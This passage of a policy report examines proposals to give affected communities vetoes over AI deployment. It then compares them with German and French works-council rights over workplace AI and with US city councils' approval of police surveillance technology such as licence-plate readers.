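Under the same formula, a rule requiring restraint above about 0.64 would leave institutions worse off than no rule at all, and at full restraint each would have a payoff of −0.3. Universities might therefore accept a mild veto but oppose a strict one. This calculation assumes that a veto doesn't change the payoffs. The paper lists an extra cost and extra prestige for the veto case, but uses neither in its printed equations.

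A real test would compare universities that adopted binding committees with similar ones that didn't, and track what happened to their research. Sahoo and colleagues call for such work, including records of actual veto decisions and long-term studies of how research ends up in weapons.

### When the committee could step in

The committee would get involved when a university accepts defence funding, licenses research, lets research go into real use, or releases code, models or data to a public repository. It would need credible, documented evidence of a listed risk. The suggested risks are:

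- autonomous weapons without meaningful human control;
- mass surveillance of political opponents or ethnic minorities;
- violations of humanitarian or human rights law;
- systems designed to enable forced displacement or ethnic cleansing.

The proposal covers military and surveillance uses, so it wouldn't help most people who might want a veto over AI in their workplace or city. The benefits office's fraud software, for example, probably wouldn't qualify unless it violated human rights law.

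Even a narrow list is hard to turn into rules. One sample rule lets the committee veto work with a direct application to autonomous weapons if a defence agency funded it, a defence organisation has approached the researcher about deploying it, or the publication explicitly discusses weapons. Suppose a drone company pays a university team to write software that lets a group of drones follow a moving vehicle. No defence agency is involved yet, and the paper discusses only wildlife tracking. The committee couldn't veto the work, although its military use is obvious.

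The deadline for defence grants also favours the university. The licensing office or grants administrator has ten days to write a memo on the risks, and the committee must decide within 30 days. If it doesn't, the university may take the money. A committee that can't get enough members together in August would lose its veto over that month's grants. An enforceable veto needs the opposite default, so that a missed deadline blocks the grant. The committee also needs better information than a memo from an office whose job is to bring in grants or licences.

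Sahoo and colleagues say the veto would leave researchers free to investigate and publish anything. But their sample grant condition requires the committee to review some research before publication, and in their history of face recognition they list publication among the missed chances for a veto. They would need to settle whether the veto applies to publication before asking universities to agree to it, because many scientists who would let a committee refuse a licence would object if it could delay a paper.

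### Two seats out of eight

The paper's boldest demand is that affected communities should "directly hold veto authority". The sample committee charter gives them less power than that. The committee has three faculty researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two community representatives and one legal expert, and a veto takes five votes. If the three researchers oppose a veto, the community representatives need the votes of both ethicists or policy experts and the legal expert. Philadelphia's residents had a larger share of the seats on their Model Cities policy committee, with five out of eleven.

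The community representatives would have some advantages over ordinary consultees. Communities would choose them, and they could start a case themselves. The university would pay them $50 to $100 an hour, or $5,000 to $10,000 a year, and cover travel, training, interpreters and an independent lawyer. The pay matters because someone who reads a technical file unpaid after work is at a disadvantage to a professor who reads it as part of the job.

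It is less clear how communities would choose their representatives. If the university licenses face recognition to a police force abroad, the people most at risk are those it polices. They may not be able to elect or nominate someone without putting that person in danger. Exiles or a campaign group could speak for them, but the university would have to decide which ones, and so would be choosing who can veto its own licence.

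Researchers could appeal a veto to a university appeals board, which could reverse it for a procedural or factual error. The committee would also review every veto each year. The sample procedure doesn't let a community appeal when it loses a vote, so an appeal can never impose a veto. But Sahoo and colleagues want university charters to stop administrators from overriding the committee. If that held, the committee would have a protection that Google's council and Axon's board lacked.

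### Which routes could block a deployment?

Sahoo and colleagues argue that veto powers are well established in other fields, citing nuclear safeguards, research ethics boards and export controls. They also argue that AI vetoes need no new treaties, government powers or institutions. This second claim is too optimistic, because they want federal law to protect people who use the veto from retaliation, and they acknowledge that universities generally have no committee of this kind. Still, several of the routes they propose could start without legislation.

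University contracts are the most promising. A licence for face recognition could forbid mass surveillance of ethnic minorities, require yearly reports and let the university audit the customer. The sample clause lets the university end the licence or seek an injunction if the customer breaks the terms, so a court could enforce the ban. But because the contract is between the university and the customer, the people under surveillance would usually have no right to sue under it and would depend on the university to take a paying customer to court. A company that can rebuild the system from published papers may not need the licence.

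Research funders could reach many universities at once by requiring a review committee as a condition of their grants. Sahoo and colleagues draft such a condition for the US National Science Foundation, under which research on autonomous systems must be reviewed by a committee with at least two faculty members, one ethicist or policy expert and two community representatives. The draft doesn't require universities to follow the committee's recommendations, so the committee could be purely advisory. A separate sample regulation does. Sahoo and colleagues also list DARPA, the US military's research agency, among the funders that could set such conditions, but an agency that exists to develop military technology seems unlikely to fund committees that can block it.

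Conferences would ask authors to disclose foreseeable military uses but wouldn't block anything. Authors could attach conditions, such as a ban on use in autonomous weapons. A weapons company that ignored the conditions would face disapproval from other researchers, which might not deter it.

Repositories such as Hugging Face and GitHub control access to the files people download. They could require users to state their intended use, limit access to approved users, and remove a model if someone breaks the conditions. These measures might stop a company that needs future updates, but they couldn't recall copies already downloaded. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that users can also lie about their plans or share files elsewhere. They also propose professional codes of conduct, but admit that these bind nobody without an institution backing them.

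None of these routes covers a company that builds an AI system with its own staff and money and sells it directly to customers. Government licensing could, but it would normally give the power to a regulator rather than the people affected. The most detailed veto proposal for AI therefore does not cover a large part of commercial deployment.

### A veto that is really a petition

Sahoo and Chhawacharia cover a wider range of AI systems and match public involvement to risk. Low-risk systems would get public comments and hearings, and medium-risk systems would get citizen panels and workshops. For high-risk systems, stakeholder groups would have formal decision-making authority, "including veto rights".

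An appendix explains how these veto rights would work. An affected community could petition for an independent review. A safety committee would then have to reconsider the system, and the deployer would have to show that it had reduced the risk. This would help claimants because they would no longer have to prove that the fraud software was unfair, which requires data that only the office holds. But the committee could accept the office's evidence and approve the software again, so claimants would have a right to have the software reconsidered, but not to veto it.

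The committee's powers depend on an "Incident Severity Score" from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, the score is a weighted average of four ratings: how much a system harms democracy, how easily someone could exploit it, how widely the problem could spread, and how many people it reaches. If the score is above 0.6, the committee may demand changes or an impact assessment with 15 to 30 days of consultation. If it is above 0.8, the committee may temporarily suspend the deployment.

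The choice of weights can determine whether the committee can demand changes to the fraud software. Suppose the software is rated 0.9 for harm and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on the other three criteria. If all four count equally, the score is about 0.58 and the committee can't demand changes. Claimants might reasonably think harm should count for more. If harm has a weight of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each, the score is 0.64 and the committee can demand them.

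Stakeholder groups propose the weights. If they can't agree after a round of deliberation, the paper's rule is that decisions default to the most protective assessment from the communities directly affected, which in this example would be the claimants' 0.64. This rule could give claimants more power than their supposed veto, but it isn't clear whether it settles only the score or also how the committee responds to it.

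Sahoo and Chhawacharia would introduce all this in four phases over about six years:

- For the first two years, cities would run trials on political chatbots and content moderation.
- In years three and four, scoring would become compulsory for automated political advertising, synthetic news and chatbots aimed at voters. Committees could order a shutdown.
- In years five and six, compulsory rules would extend to medium-risk systems, with local boards overseeing those that have mainly local effects.
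- After that, regulators would keep revising the rules as they learned what worked.

The paper's reasons for going slowly are sensible. Regulators lack technical skills, companies will resist, and rules made without first involving the public may lack legitimacy. But companies would have two years to deploy systems before any rule became compulsory, and by then objections would be harder to act on. The paper also concedes that there are few ways to force powerful AI companies to comply.

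There is no evidence yet on how well the score works. Sahoo and Chhawacharia plan to apply it to past failures, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, to see whether it would have triggered action. That is worth doing, but they should also test it on systems that caused no harm, because a score that flags every system isn't much use.

### Setting the threshold in advance

Bao and colleagues write mostly about how to evaluate language models when people's values conflict. In one paragraph of an appendix, they recommend that organisations behind high-risk deployments set up paid community steering bodies and give affected groups authority over "evaluation priorities and deployment thresholds". They want contracts, procurement rules or regulation to guarantee these powers.

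A group with authority over a threshold sets the terms on which a system may run, but unlike a group with a veto, it can't refuse a system that meets them. Suppose a claimants' body decides that the fraud software may run only if it wrongly refuses fewer than 2% of valid claims. The software stays off if a test finds 4%, but goes ahead if the test finds 1.5%, even if the claimants have since turned against it. Unlike the veto holders in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the claimants make the proposal themselves.

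The power to decide what gets evaluated matters just as much as the veto, because a veto alone can't make a company test its software. A body with that power could demand an error rate for self-employed claimants before it agreed to the software's use. The office could still get around a badly chosen threshold. For example, if the rule covered only wrongful refusals, the software could delay difficult claims for months and still pass.

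Bao and colleagues don't say who would sit on these bodies, how they would vote or who could overrule them. They define legitimate stakeholders broadly, to include groups with a material interest in the system's decision through their welfare, rights, institutional role, expertise or accountability. In their example of a suspected data leak at a hospital, the stakeholders are the patients, compliance officers, board and contractor. If a steering body represented all four, the other three might easily outvote the patients.

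### Influence without a veto

In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that outsiders should be able to challenge companies' decisions about AI, as citizens can challenge government decisions through courts and ombudsmen. They think this requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and independent sources of information. A challenger asks someone to reconsider or overturn a decision, while a veto holder must consent before it takes effect. The two can overlap if a court or regulator can stop a deployment after a challenge.

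Cohen and Suzor are wary of participation run by companies. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to vote on and propose rules for its Claude model, and Meta has tried citizen assemblies. The company usually chooses the questions in such exercises, and it may leave out ones that threaten its business. Cohen and Suzor also point out that a majority can miss a harm that falls mainly on a minority. Most people want to be free from harassment, but those who never experience a particular kind of harassment may not vote for a rule against it.

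They raise a problem for public deliberation that also applies to vetoes. A veto needs a named holder, and it is hard to say who "the public" is for a general-purpose model, because its uses and effects keep changing. Claimants can elect a panel to decide on the benefits office's software, but a chatbot might affect schoolchildren this year and translators the next. Translators without a seat on the chatbot's panel can't use the panel's veto, but they could still challenge the company if the law let any affected group do so. This is a good reason to have both panel vetoes and a legal right to challenge.

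Activists in San Francisco have stopped driverless cars without a legal right to do so, by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Cohen and Suzor mention this as a kind of protest that official procedures can't accommodate. Like an override, a cone stops one car but leaves the company free to operate the rest.

*The Right to AI* goes further in principle. It describes a ladder with four tiers of control, rising from consumer choice to private companies, then government, then citizens. In the top tier, citizen assemblies would oversee deployment and communities would set a system's goals and ethical limits, while specialists would still guide technical decisions in fields such as medicine and aviation. The paper's practical recommendations are more modest. Cities and civic groups would create local AI councils with advisory roles that "may gain decision-making authority" over time. The paper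 mentions laws that give councils partial authority over deployments as one way to reach a higher tier, but its recommendations don't include a veto. Without a deadline or a law requiring the change, a city could keep its council advisory indefinitely.

The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues published in 2025, sets out milestones for making decisions about AI more democratic. It can help describe how much power an organisation has handed over, but it doesn't give anyone a veto.

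The best-known demand for public consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would far outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which no current system does. The prohibition would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

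Like a strong veto, this condition would keep the prohibition in place unless someone showed that the public agreed to lift it. It would also apply before development, much earlier than the other proposals. But the statement is an open letter with no legal force, and it doesn't specify who would speak for the public or how much support would be enough. A government that adopted the condition could use an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and each might produce a different result. The condition also isn't a stakeholder veto in the usual sense. If 70% of voters supported superintelligence, the public would arguably have bought in, and workers who expected to lose their jobs to it would have no separate right to refuse.

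## What has happened where workers can block workplace technology?

German employees already have much of the power that these proposals would give. If the staff of a workplace have elected a works council to represent them, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing certain kinds of technology. French employers must consult their works councils but don't need their agreement. French courts have still suspended several AI tools since 2025 because employers didn't wait for the consultation to finish.

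### Which technology needs agreement in Germany?

Section 87(1) of Germany's Works Constitution Act, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, lists 14 matters subject to co-determination, including working hours, leave and bonus rates. Number 6 covers introducing or using equipment "designed to monitor" how employees behave or perform. If the employer and works council can't agree on one of these matters, an arbitration board decides, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*.

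The Federal Labour Court treats equipment as "designed to monitor" if it is objectively suitable for storing data on performance, as the law firm GÖRG (2024) explains. A help-desk program that records who closed which request, and when, would meet that test even if the employer bought it only to keep track of customers.

SHRM's *Germany headset system monitoring subject to co-determination* describes how far this goes. A company gave branch staff headsets so that they could talk to one another. Staff took any headset from a shared pool each day, nobody noted who had which, and the system didn't need to record a word for the rule to apply. The headsets still required agreement. (Because one IT department ran the system for several branches, the right belonged to the central works council, which represents staff across the company, and not to the local one that had complained.)

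Most AI tools that staff use through company accounts keep some record of who used them and when, so number 6 probably covers them too. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) advises employers to check each case, because not every AI tool triggers every right.

Another law firm, Luther, argues that the Federal Labour Court has misread the law for decades, so that the rule now covers practically every piece of software. It adds that some works councils obstruct projects just to exercise their rights. The headset case supports the complaint about breadth. The complaint about obstruction is harder to judge, because a council that refuses a program over its activity logs may really be worried about the logs.

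More oddly, the right depends on whether the technology monitors workers, not on whether it harms them. Number 6 wouldn't apply if a company bought translation software that replaced half its translators but stored nothing about the work of the rest. Under section 90, the employer would have to inform the works council about plans to use AI and consult it early enough for its objections to influence those plans, but wouldn't need its agreement.

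The works council has more power over personnel rules. Employers need its approval to set general criteria for assessing staff or guidelines on whom to recruit, transfer or dismiss. Under Section 95(2a), the guidelines need approval even if the employer uses AI to draft them. The translators' works council could therefore hold up an AI-drafted rule for choosing which translators to dismiss, but not necessarily the software that made them redundant.

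If the benefits office were in Germany, its four reviewers would come under a separate law for public employees. Its monitoring rule is nearly identical, but GÖRG reports that a court has read it more narrowly, to cover only equipment that puts staff under actual "monitoring pressure". The reviewers might still have a say over software that timed each approval. Both laws give the right to staff, so claimants would have no say.

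### How the works council can be overruled

Suppose a delivery company wants AI software that assigns routes and scores its drivers, and the works council objects. The council can demand the relevant documents and call in an expert. It would normally have to show that it needed one, but section 80(3) treats an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council must still agree the details with the employer, so the two might argue over the expert's fee.

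If the company switches on the software anyway, the works council can ask a labour court for an injunction. The law also protects council members from obstruction and from being disadvantaged because of their role. The council therefore has most of what an enforceable veto requires, including a defined trigger, access to information and a court that can stop the employer.

What it lacks is the last word. If talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which works as follows:

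1. The employer and the works council each appoint the same number of members, and together choose an independent chair. If they can't agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one.
2. The committee hears both sides and votes without the chair.
3. If the vote is tied, the members discuss the matter again and the chair joins the next vote.
4. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement. Either side then has two weeks to challenge it in the labour court on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers.

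Each side has two members, so if they vote along party lines, the chair, who is an outsider, breaks the tie. The company can therefore get its software over the works council's objection by persuading the chair, and the council can get strict limits the same way. Neither side can prevent a decision by boycotting the committee, because the chair and the remaining members can decide without the absent side. The works council can't call a strike either, since the Act forbids industrial action between it and the employer.

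On Arnstein's ladder this is partnership rather than a veto, and it changes how the two sides bargain. A group with an absolute veto compares the company's offer with no deployment, while the drivers' works council has to compare it with what the chair would probably impose. For example, the company might want to keep drivers' scores for 12 months and the council might want one month. If both expect the chair to choose three months, neither gains much by holding out for its first choice.

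The company has other reasons to compromise. It pays for the committee, and the Act requires the committee to act "without delay" but sets no deadline. A company that wants its software running soon may accept tighter limits than it expects the chair to impose.

Either side can normally cancel a works agreement with three months' notice, but on matters that the committee can decide, the agreement's terms continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them. Cancelling therefore wouldn't let the company drop the limit on drivers' scores and start keeping them for a year, nor would it let the works council shut down software that the agreement permits.

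The right is also defensive. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* gives the example of electronic time recording, which a works council can't demand under number 6, though it has a say in the form once the employer decides to introduce it. Drivers who wanted software to prove that their routes were too long would need the company's agreement.

### The Hamburg ChatGPT case

A January 2024 case in the Hamburg labour court showed how an employer can stay outside the rule. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), a medical technology manufacturer published guidelines and allowed its staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools at work, through private accounts and at their own expense. The works council asked for a temporary injunction to prohibit staff from using the tools and make the company take the information off its intranet.

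The court refused. Bird & Bird explain that it saw no risk of the employer monitoring anyone, because employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a browser. LexBlog reports that the court also rejected the works council's arguments based on its rights over staff conduct and health protection.

The decision makes sense under a rule about monitoring, because an employer generally can't see what happens in an employee's private account. If the manufacturer had bought company accounts and could look up who used them, the works council's case would have been much stronger.

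Staff had less say over the tool because they paid for their own accounts instead of getting them from their employer. Anything they typed went to a service with which the manufacturer had no company account. An employer that wanted to avoid negotiations could copy this arrangement, but it would lose control over its own data.

### France's first suspension

In France, companies with at least 50 employees must inform and consult the works council when they introduce new technologies. The council's opinion isn't binding, as Ogletree Deakins stresses, so a company can deploy a system that the council has rejected, but it must wait until the consultation ends.

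Consultation with the works council is usually short. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* gives the period as one month, or two if the council brings in an expert. During that time the council is entitled to precise written information and a reasoned reply to its comments, and it can ask a judge to order the employer to hand over any missing information.

CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA* describes a company that told its works council in January 2024 that it planned to introduce several AI applications. The council asked for a consultation, but the company replied that it only had to inform the council. The council sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. In November the council went back to court because the company had put the tools into use without waiting for its opinion.

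The company said it was only running a pilot. The court in Nanterre, near Paris, disagreed because everyone who reported to the chief operating officer already had access to one program, Finovox, and the whole communications department had received training in another, Synthesia. On 14 February 2025 the court suspended the project until the consultation ended.

The works council had asked for a penalty of €50,000 a day for each violation. The court set it at €1,000 a day for 90 days, so the daily penalties for a single continuing violation would total at most €90,000. It also awarded €5,000 in damages. That may not deter a large employer. If 300 employees each saved 20 minutes a day and their time cost €40 an hour, the tools would be worth €4,000 a day, four times the daily penalty. But managers also have another reason to obey, because obstructing a works council is a criminal offence in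 France.

The company gained little from refusing to consult the council. If it had opened a consultation in January 2024, it could probably have finished by the end of March and then deployed the tools whatever the council thought. Instead it spent 13 months in dispute and ended up with a suspension.

### Pilots, updates and replacements

Employers and works councils have since taken similar disputes to several other French courts.

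| Court and date | What the employer introduced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI tools at a press group | Use suspended until the consultation ended |
| Paris, September 2025 | A generative AI platform and a new version of a chatbot at France Télévisions | Platform suspended, chatbot allowed |
| Nanterre, January 2026 | Two new personnel programs at CS Group France | Consultation ordered |
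| Paris, February 2026 | A trial of Microsoft's Copilot 365 | No consultation needed |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | An editorial assistant and other AI tools at a media company | Use suspended until the consultation ended |

The judge in Créteil thought it beyond serious dispute that AI was a new technology that could affect working conditions in the press. According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, the works council had also wanted to stop the company's internal working groups on AI, but the court let them continue. A company can therefore study AI before consulting its works council, but it can't start using it.

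The Copilot case suggests that a real trial is allowed too. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* explains that the trial was due to last four months and involved only volunteers. The judge also considered the likely effects on health and working conditions too slight or speculative to require a consultation. In Nanterre the year before, the supposed pilot had already spread through whole departments. CMS accepts that a works council could demand a consultation if an employer let a trial continue until the decision was effectively made.

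Updates to existing tools are harder cases. In *Ordonnance de référé* (2025), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris considered two tools at France Télévisions, the public broadcaster. One was Raiponse, a chatbot that staff had used for simple personnel questions since November 2022, after the works council gave its opinion on it. In March 2025 the broadcaster replaced the chatbot's older language software with a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The new version covered more topics and could also summarise, translate and draft text.

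The judge ruled that the update needed no new consultation, because the works council hadn't shown that it could affect employees' situation. That is probably right for a chatbot that answers questions about leave. But the change from the old software to a language model was large, and the ruling shows how an employer might consult on a modest tool and later turn it into a powerful one without consulting again.

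The other tool, MedIAGen, gave staff secure access to commercial generative AI and let them build assistants for routine tasks. About 800 people had used it since the second quarter of 2024, and the broadcaster wanted to offer it to everyone. The broadcaster argued that MedIAGen was optional and only a safer way to use tools that staff were already opening in their browsers. The judge suspended it until the broadcaster had properly consulted the works council, with a penalty of €1,500 a day for up to six months.

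Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who works with the firm CMS Francis Lefebvre, welcomes the chatbot ruling in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* but criticises the MedIAGen ruling. The judge conceded that nobody yet knew the platform's precise effects on staff. Loiseau thinks she ordered a consultation on a mere suspicion of risk, even though 800 people had used the platform long enough for any effects to show.

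However, France Télévisions was in a better position than the works council to know how those 800 people's work had changed. If a council had to prove the effects before being consulted, it would need the information it hopes to get from the consultation. Loiseau asks only for objective signs of a foreseeable risk, which is a reasonable test, but MedIAGen seems to meet it. The broadcaster's own documents listed operational efficiency as one of MedIAGen's aims and described assistants that would automate everyday tasks.

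His other, stronger objection is that suspending a tool makes sense only if the consultation can still change something, since otherwise the suspension burdens the company for nothing. An employer can still change or withdraw software after months of use, which it can't do with a finished office move, but it becomes less willing to do so as more people rely on the software.

CS Group France was replacing one personnel program with two others, Cornerstone Skills and Napta. It paused deployment while it waited for the court's decision (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, 2026). The old program already used AI, but Mondaq's *CSE et déploiement d'outils IA* lists important differences. The old program covered two business units, while the new ones would cover everyone. Their data would feed into annual reviews and project assignments, and management had presented their use as compulsory. The court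 ordered a consultation, with a penalty of €500 for each day of delay.

The appeal ruling of May 2026 matters most for future cases because the other rulings came from lower courts. According to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), the media company had issued rules on using ChatGPT and put its own assistant on the intranet, where journalists could use it to transcribe recordings, correct text and get ideas for headlines. The court held that a technology counts as new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere. Some employees had already used AI on their own initiative, but this made no difference.

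The employer in Hamburg had also issued rules on ChatGPT, but it hadn't provided a tool of its own, so the two rulings don't directly conflict. The German court asked whether the employer could monitor staff, while the French court asked whether the tools could change employees' work. French employees can therefore be consulted about more kinds of AI, but German employees have more power over the kinds their law covers.

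Consulting a works council may not change an employer's plans. All these French orders came before the works council had given its opinion, so they don't show whether the employer later listened to it. France Televisions could consult on MedIAGen for two months and then launch it unchanged. Measuring the effect of consultation would require comparing the tools employers proposed with the ones they deployed.

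On 30 September 2026, a union at RATP, the Paris public transport operator, formally complained that management was deploying AI without informing or consulting staff representatives. ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) notes that workplace elections were due three weeks later, which gave the union another reason to raise the matter then.

### Job cuts at a French publisher

A September 2026 ruling went further than a consultation. Gisi, which publishes trade magazines such as *L'Usine nouvelle*, planned to cut eight sub-editing jobs as it introduced AI. Sub-editors check, improve and lay out other journalists' articles. AFP's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA* reports that the company expected AI to do 70% of their tasks and wanted two new editors to do the rest.

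The company's own figures suggest that the two people Gisi planned to assign to the remaining 30% of the sub-editors' work would be too few. If the eight sub-editors work full time, that 30% would fill 2.4 jobs. If AI could do only 60% of the work, the rest would fill 3.2.

The works council went to the court in Créteil, which found that the company hadn't tested the new arrangement under real working conditions. Without such a test, the court said, the plan posed a serious risk to the physical and mental health of several groups of employees. It suspended the job cuts until the company had carried out full tests. Gisi said it would continue testing by producing complete issues, and did not rule out an appeal.

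The court order gave Gisi's staff a full test of the new arrangement, which an ordinary veto wouldn't have done. But they won the order by convincing a judge that their health was at risk, and that argument won't be available against every AI system. If the tests go well, Gisi may also be able to cut the eight jobs without the works council's agreement.

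## What has happened where cities must approve police surveillance technology?

In more than 20 places in the United States, police need an elected council's permission to buy or use surveillance technology. Councillors can therefore veto deployment, but residents can only advise them. Seattle's council has approved all 30 technologies on the city's register. San Diego's council renewed its approval of 54 police technologies in one evening in December 2025, then withdrew it for two of them eleven months later.

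### From impact report to lawsuit

Campaigners began promoting these laws in 2016 under the name Community Control Over Police Surveillance. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, wrote the model bill. It requires a city department to get council approval, after a public hearing, before seeking money for, acquiring or using a new surveillance tool. A council could therefore stop a plan like Axon's Taser-equipped drones before the city bought any.

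Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) sets out the steps in San Diego:

1. The police write a policy for using the tool and present it at community meetings for every district where they plan to deploy it. They then write an impact report that draws on residents' comments.
2. The Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of volunteers, has 90 days to evaluate the tool and make recommendations.
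3. A council committee votes, followed by the full council.
4. The police report every year on how they used the tool, and the council can change or cancel its approval.

Several cities also let people sue over violations, according to NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers. Three places let courts exclude evidence that police gathered in breach of the law.

Only the council's vote binds the police. In *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, Southerland studied Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco and found that all four councils could ignore their residents' advisory body without giving a reason, whereas Meta must at least reply to its Oversight Board.

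Advising the council also takes a lot of work. Seattle's Community Surveillance Working Group had to review a 353-page document on the plate readers in police patrol cars, and the advocacy groups with seats on it received no pay. On average, nine members of the public commented on each technology. The city's review found that most participants were white and lived outside the neighbourhoods at most risk of heavy surveillance. Councillors also answer to voters who want more cameras, so they can approve a technology no matter how strongly a heavily watched neighbourhood objects.

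### What the councils approved and refused

| | Seattle | Oakland | San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 30 on the city's register | Votes scattered through meeting minutes | 54 police technologies in December 2025 |
| Approved | All 30 | Most of the known cases | All 54 |
| Amended | Some, including police plate readers | Several, including drones and body cameras | Plate readers |
| Refused or dropped | None refused, one dropped before a vote | Two types banned, one camera grant withdrawn | Approval of two withdrawn in November 2026 |
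| Known departures from residents' advice | Plate-reader data in 2021, street cameras in 2024 | Plate readers in 2025 | Plate readers in 2023 and 2025 |

Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* includes minor items, such as a spotting scope for reading electricity meters, alongside phone-extraction tools and hidden cameras. Only one proposal failed, a system for locating gunshots, which the mayor dropped in May 2024 before the council voted.

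Seattle's working group asked the city council to keep plate-reader data for 45 days instead of 90. The council chose 90 days, but the final policy let police access the data only for specific criminal investigations. In 2024 the council approved street cameras and a "real-time crime center" that combines video and other data, though the working group supported neither (The Urbanist). The council extended both a year later in two 7–2 votes, after three hours of mostly hostile public comment (KUOW (2025)).

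Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has had more success. While reviewing a crime analysis tool, it discovered that the software could also predict crime. It proposed bans on predictive policing and biometric surveillance, and the council adopted both in January 2021. The commission also opposed a $75,000 grant for private cameras in Chinatown that would have shared footage with the police. The proposal's backers withdrew it, and the city spent the money on street lighting.

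We can't reliably estimate from these cases how often councils depart from advice, and a simple count would hide partial successes. In November 2025 San Diego's board unanimously advised the council to stop using plate readers until the police had made a list of changes. The council kept the readers, but with weekly audits instead of quarterly ones, a change that OB Rag's *Council Committee Approves Reauthorization of License Plate Readers for San Diego Police* (2025) traces to the board's recommendations.

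Most early reviews also covered tools that police already had. Southerland points out that approving those is easier than stopping a purchase. A slow review keeps police from using a new tool but lets them go on using an old one. San Francisco's police listed 44 technologies, and more than two years after the law passed, only two had an approved policy. The police could use the other 42 in the meantime.

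### Why San Diego narrowed its law

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights that were supposed to save energy and monitor traffic. They also had cameras, which police used in investigations without telling the public. The scandal led to the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) ordinance of August 2022. Before it passed, the police won an exemption for city staff working on behalf of federal agencies, according to Gizmodo.

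The council gave the city one year to review every technology it already used, which turned out to be about 300. By July 2023 the board had fully reviewed none of them, StateScoop reported, and the council extended the deadline to September 2026. Even with the extension, the board had to review seven or eight a month.

In January 2024 the council voted 6–2 to narrow the law. The majority argued that the law was inefficient and covered uncontroversial technologies such as key cards for city buildings (Axios, 2024). The amendments exempted fixed security cameras and a long list of databases, including one that more than 80 law enforcement agencies share.

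Supporters of the original law replied that databases needed audits and limits on sharing, because other agencies might use the data against immigrants or people seeking abortions. Pegah Parsi, the board's vice chair, told Courthouse News that the city had "stripped significant amount of oversight from the community".

The board and the police had also disagreed about contracts. The board wanted to see them before giving its advice, but the law barred police from soliciting a contract until the board had finished. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's commission and had advised on San Diego's law, accepted in *San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board Needs a Re-Set* (2023) that the police were right about this. But he complained that they had had more than two years to suggest a fix before the law passed.

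The council had a good case for exempting key cards, which were in the same approval queue as drones. The exemption for databases is harder to defend, because a database can combine records from many cameras into a history of one person's movements.

In 2026, San Diego police signed a contract for Flock Nova, which analyses plate-reader data, without asking the city's privacy board. They said the software analysed only data from technology the council had already approved, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). But a council that approves a camera hasn't necessarily considered what new software could do with its pictures. The board's chair asked for a formal role in deciding which tools count as surveillance.

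### The fight over licence-plate cameras

Automated licence-plate readers photograph passing vehicles and convert their plates into text that police can search by time and place. Flock Safety, which makes Flock Nova, supplies readers to many US cities. Police value the readers for finding stolen cars and suspects. Opponents fear that federal immigration agents will get the data, and that officers will use it to track people who aren't suspected of anything.

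Oakland's commission voted 4–2 against a new Flock contract in autumn 2025, and a council committee then refused to advance it. In December the full council approved the contract for two years and about $2 million. The vote was 7–1, according to Hoodline's *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025). One condition was that the police seek bids from other suppliers, Kurrant reports. Hofer, by then a former commission member, had sued the city in November over its handling of license plate data. He had also sued in 2021, accusing the police of skipping audits and withholding information.

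San Diego's council had voted 5–3 the week before to keep its 500 readers. Tamrat reports that outside agencies accessed the data nearly 13,000 times without authorisation around the start of 2024, yet the police claimed in their annual report that there had been no such access. When a councillor asked the police chief about this, he called it "an honest miss". An annual report written by the police is a weak check if nobody else can inspect the records.

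Attempts to ban the license plate readers failed again in June 2026. KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* reports that two lawsuits then blamed the readers for mistaken identifications. Two men said police had wrongly arrested them, and another said police had shot him. In the autumn, Voice of San Diego reported that internal investigators had used the readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim they suspected he was having a sexual relationship with. The police said their policy allowed the tracking.

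On 16 November the council voted 7–0 to withdraw its approval of Flock's readers. It also withdrew approval of the streetlight cameras. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that vote as 5–2, but a copy of an NBC report gives 6–1. The mayor could have vetoed the decision but had already promised not to, and six votes would have overridden a veto. The cameras will stay up until the city and Flock agree on their removal.

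Oakland North (2025) notes that by November 2025 NBC News had counted eight other cities that had paused or cancelled their Flock contracts since the summer. That is a small number compared with the 800 contracts Flock had signed that year. Mountain View, another Californian city, also voted to terminate its contract. But in Oceanside, north of San Diego, the council voted 4–1 in September 2026 to spend $30,000 of a federal grant on maintaining the city's 18 Flock cameras, despite public opposition (inewsource (2026)).

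Even without an approval law, councils can therefore vote on plate readers whenever a contract or grant comes before them. Mayors can act too. On 19 March 2026, Seattle's new mayor, Katie Wilson, paused the city's plate readers until its policies matched new state rules, according to the Everett Post. She also paused a street camera expansion that the council had approved six months earlier.

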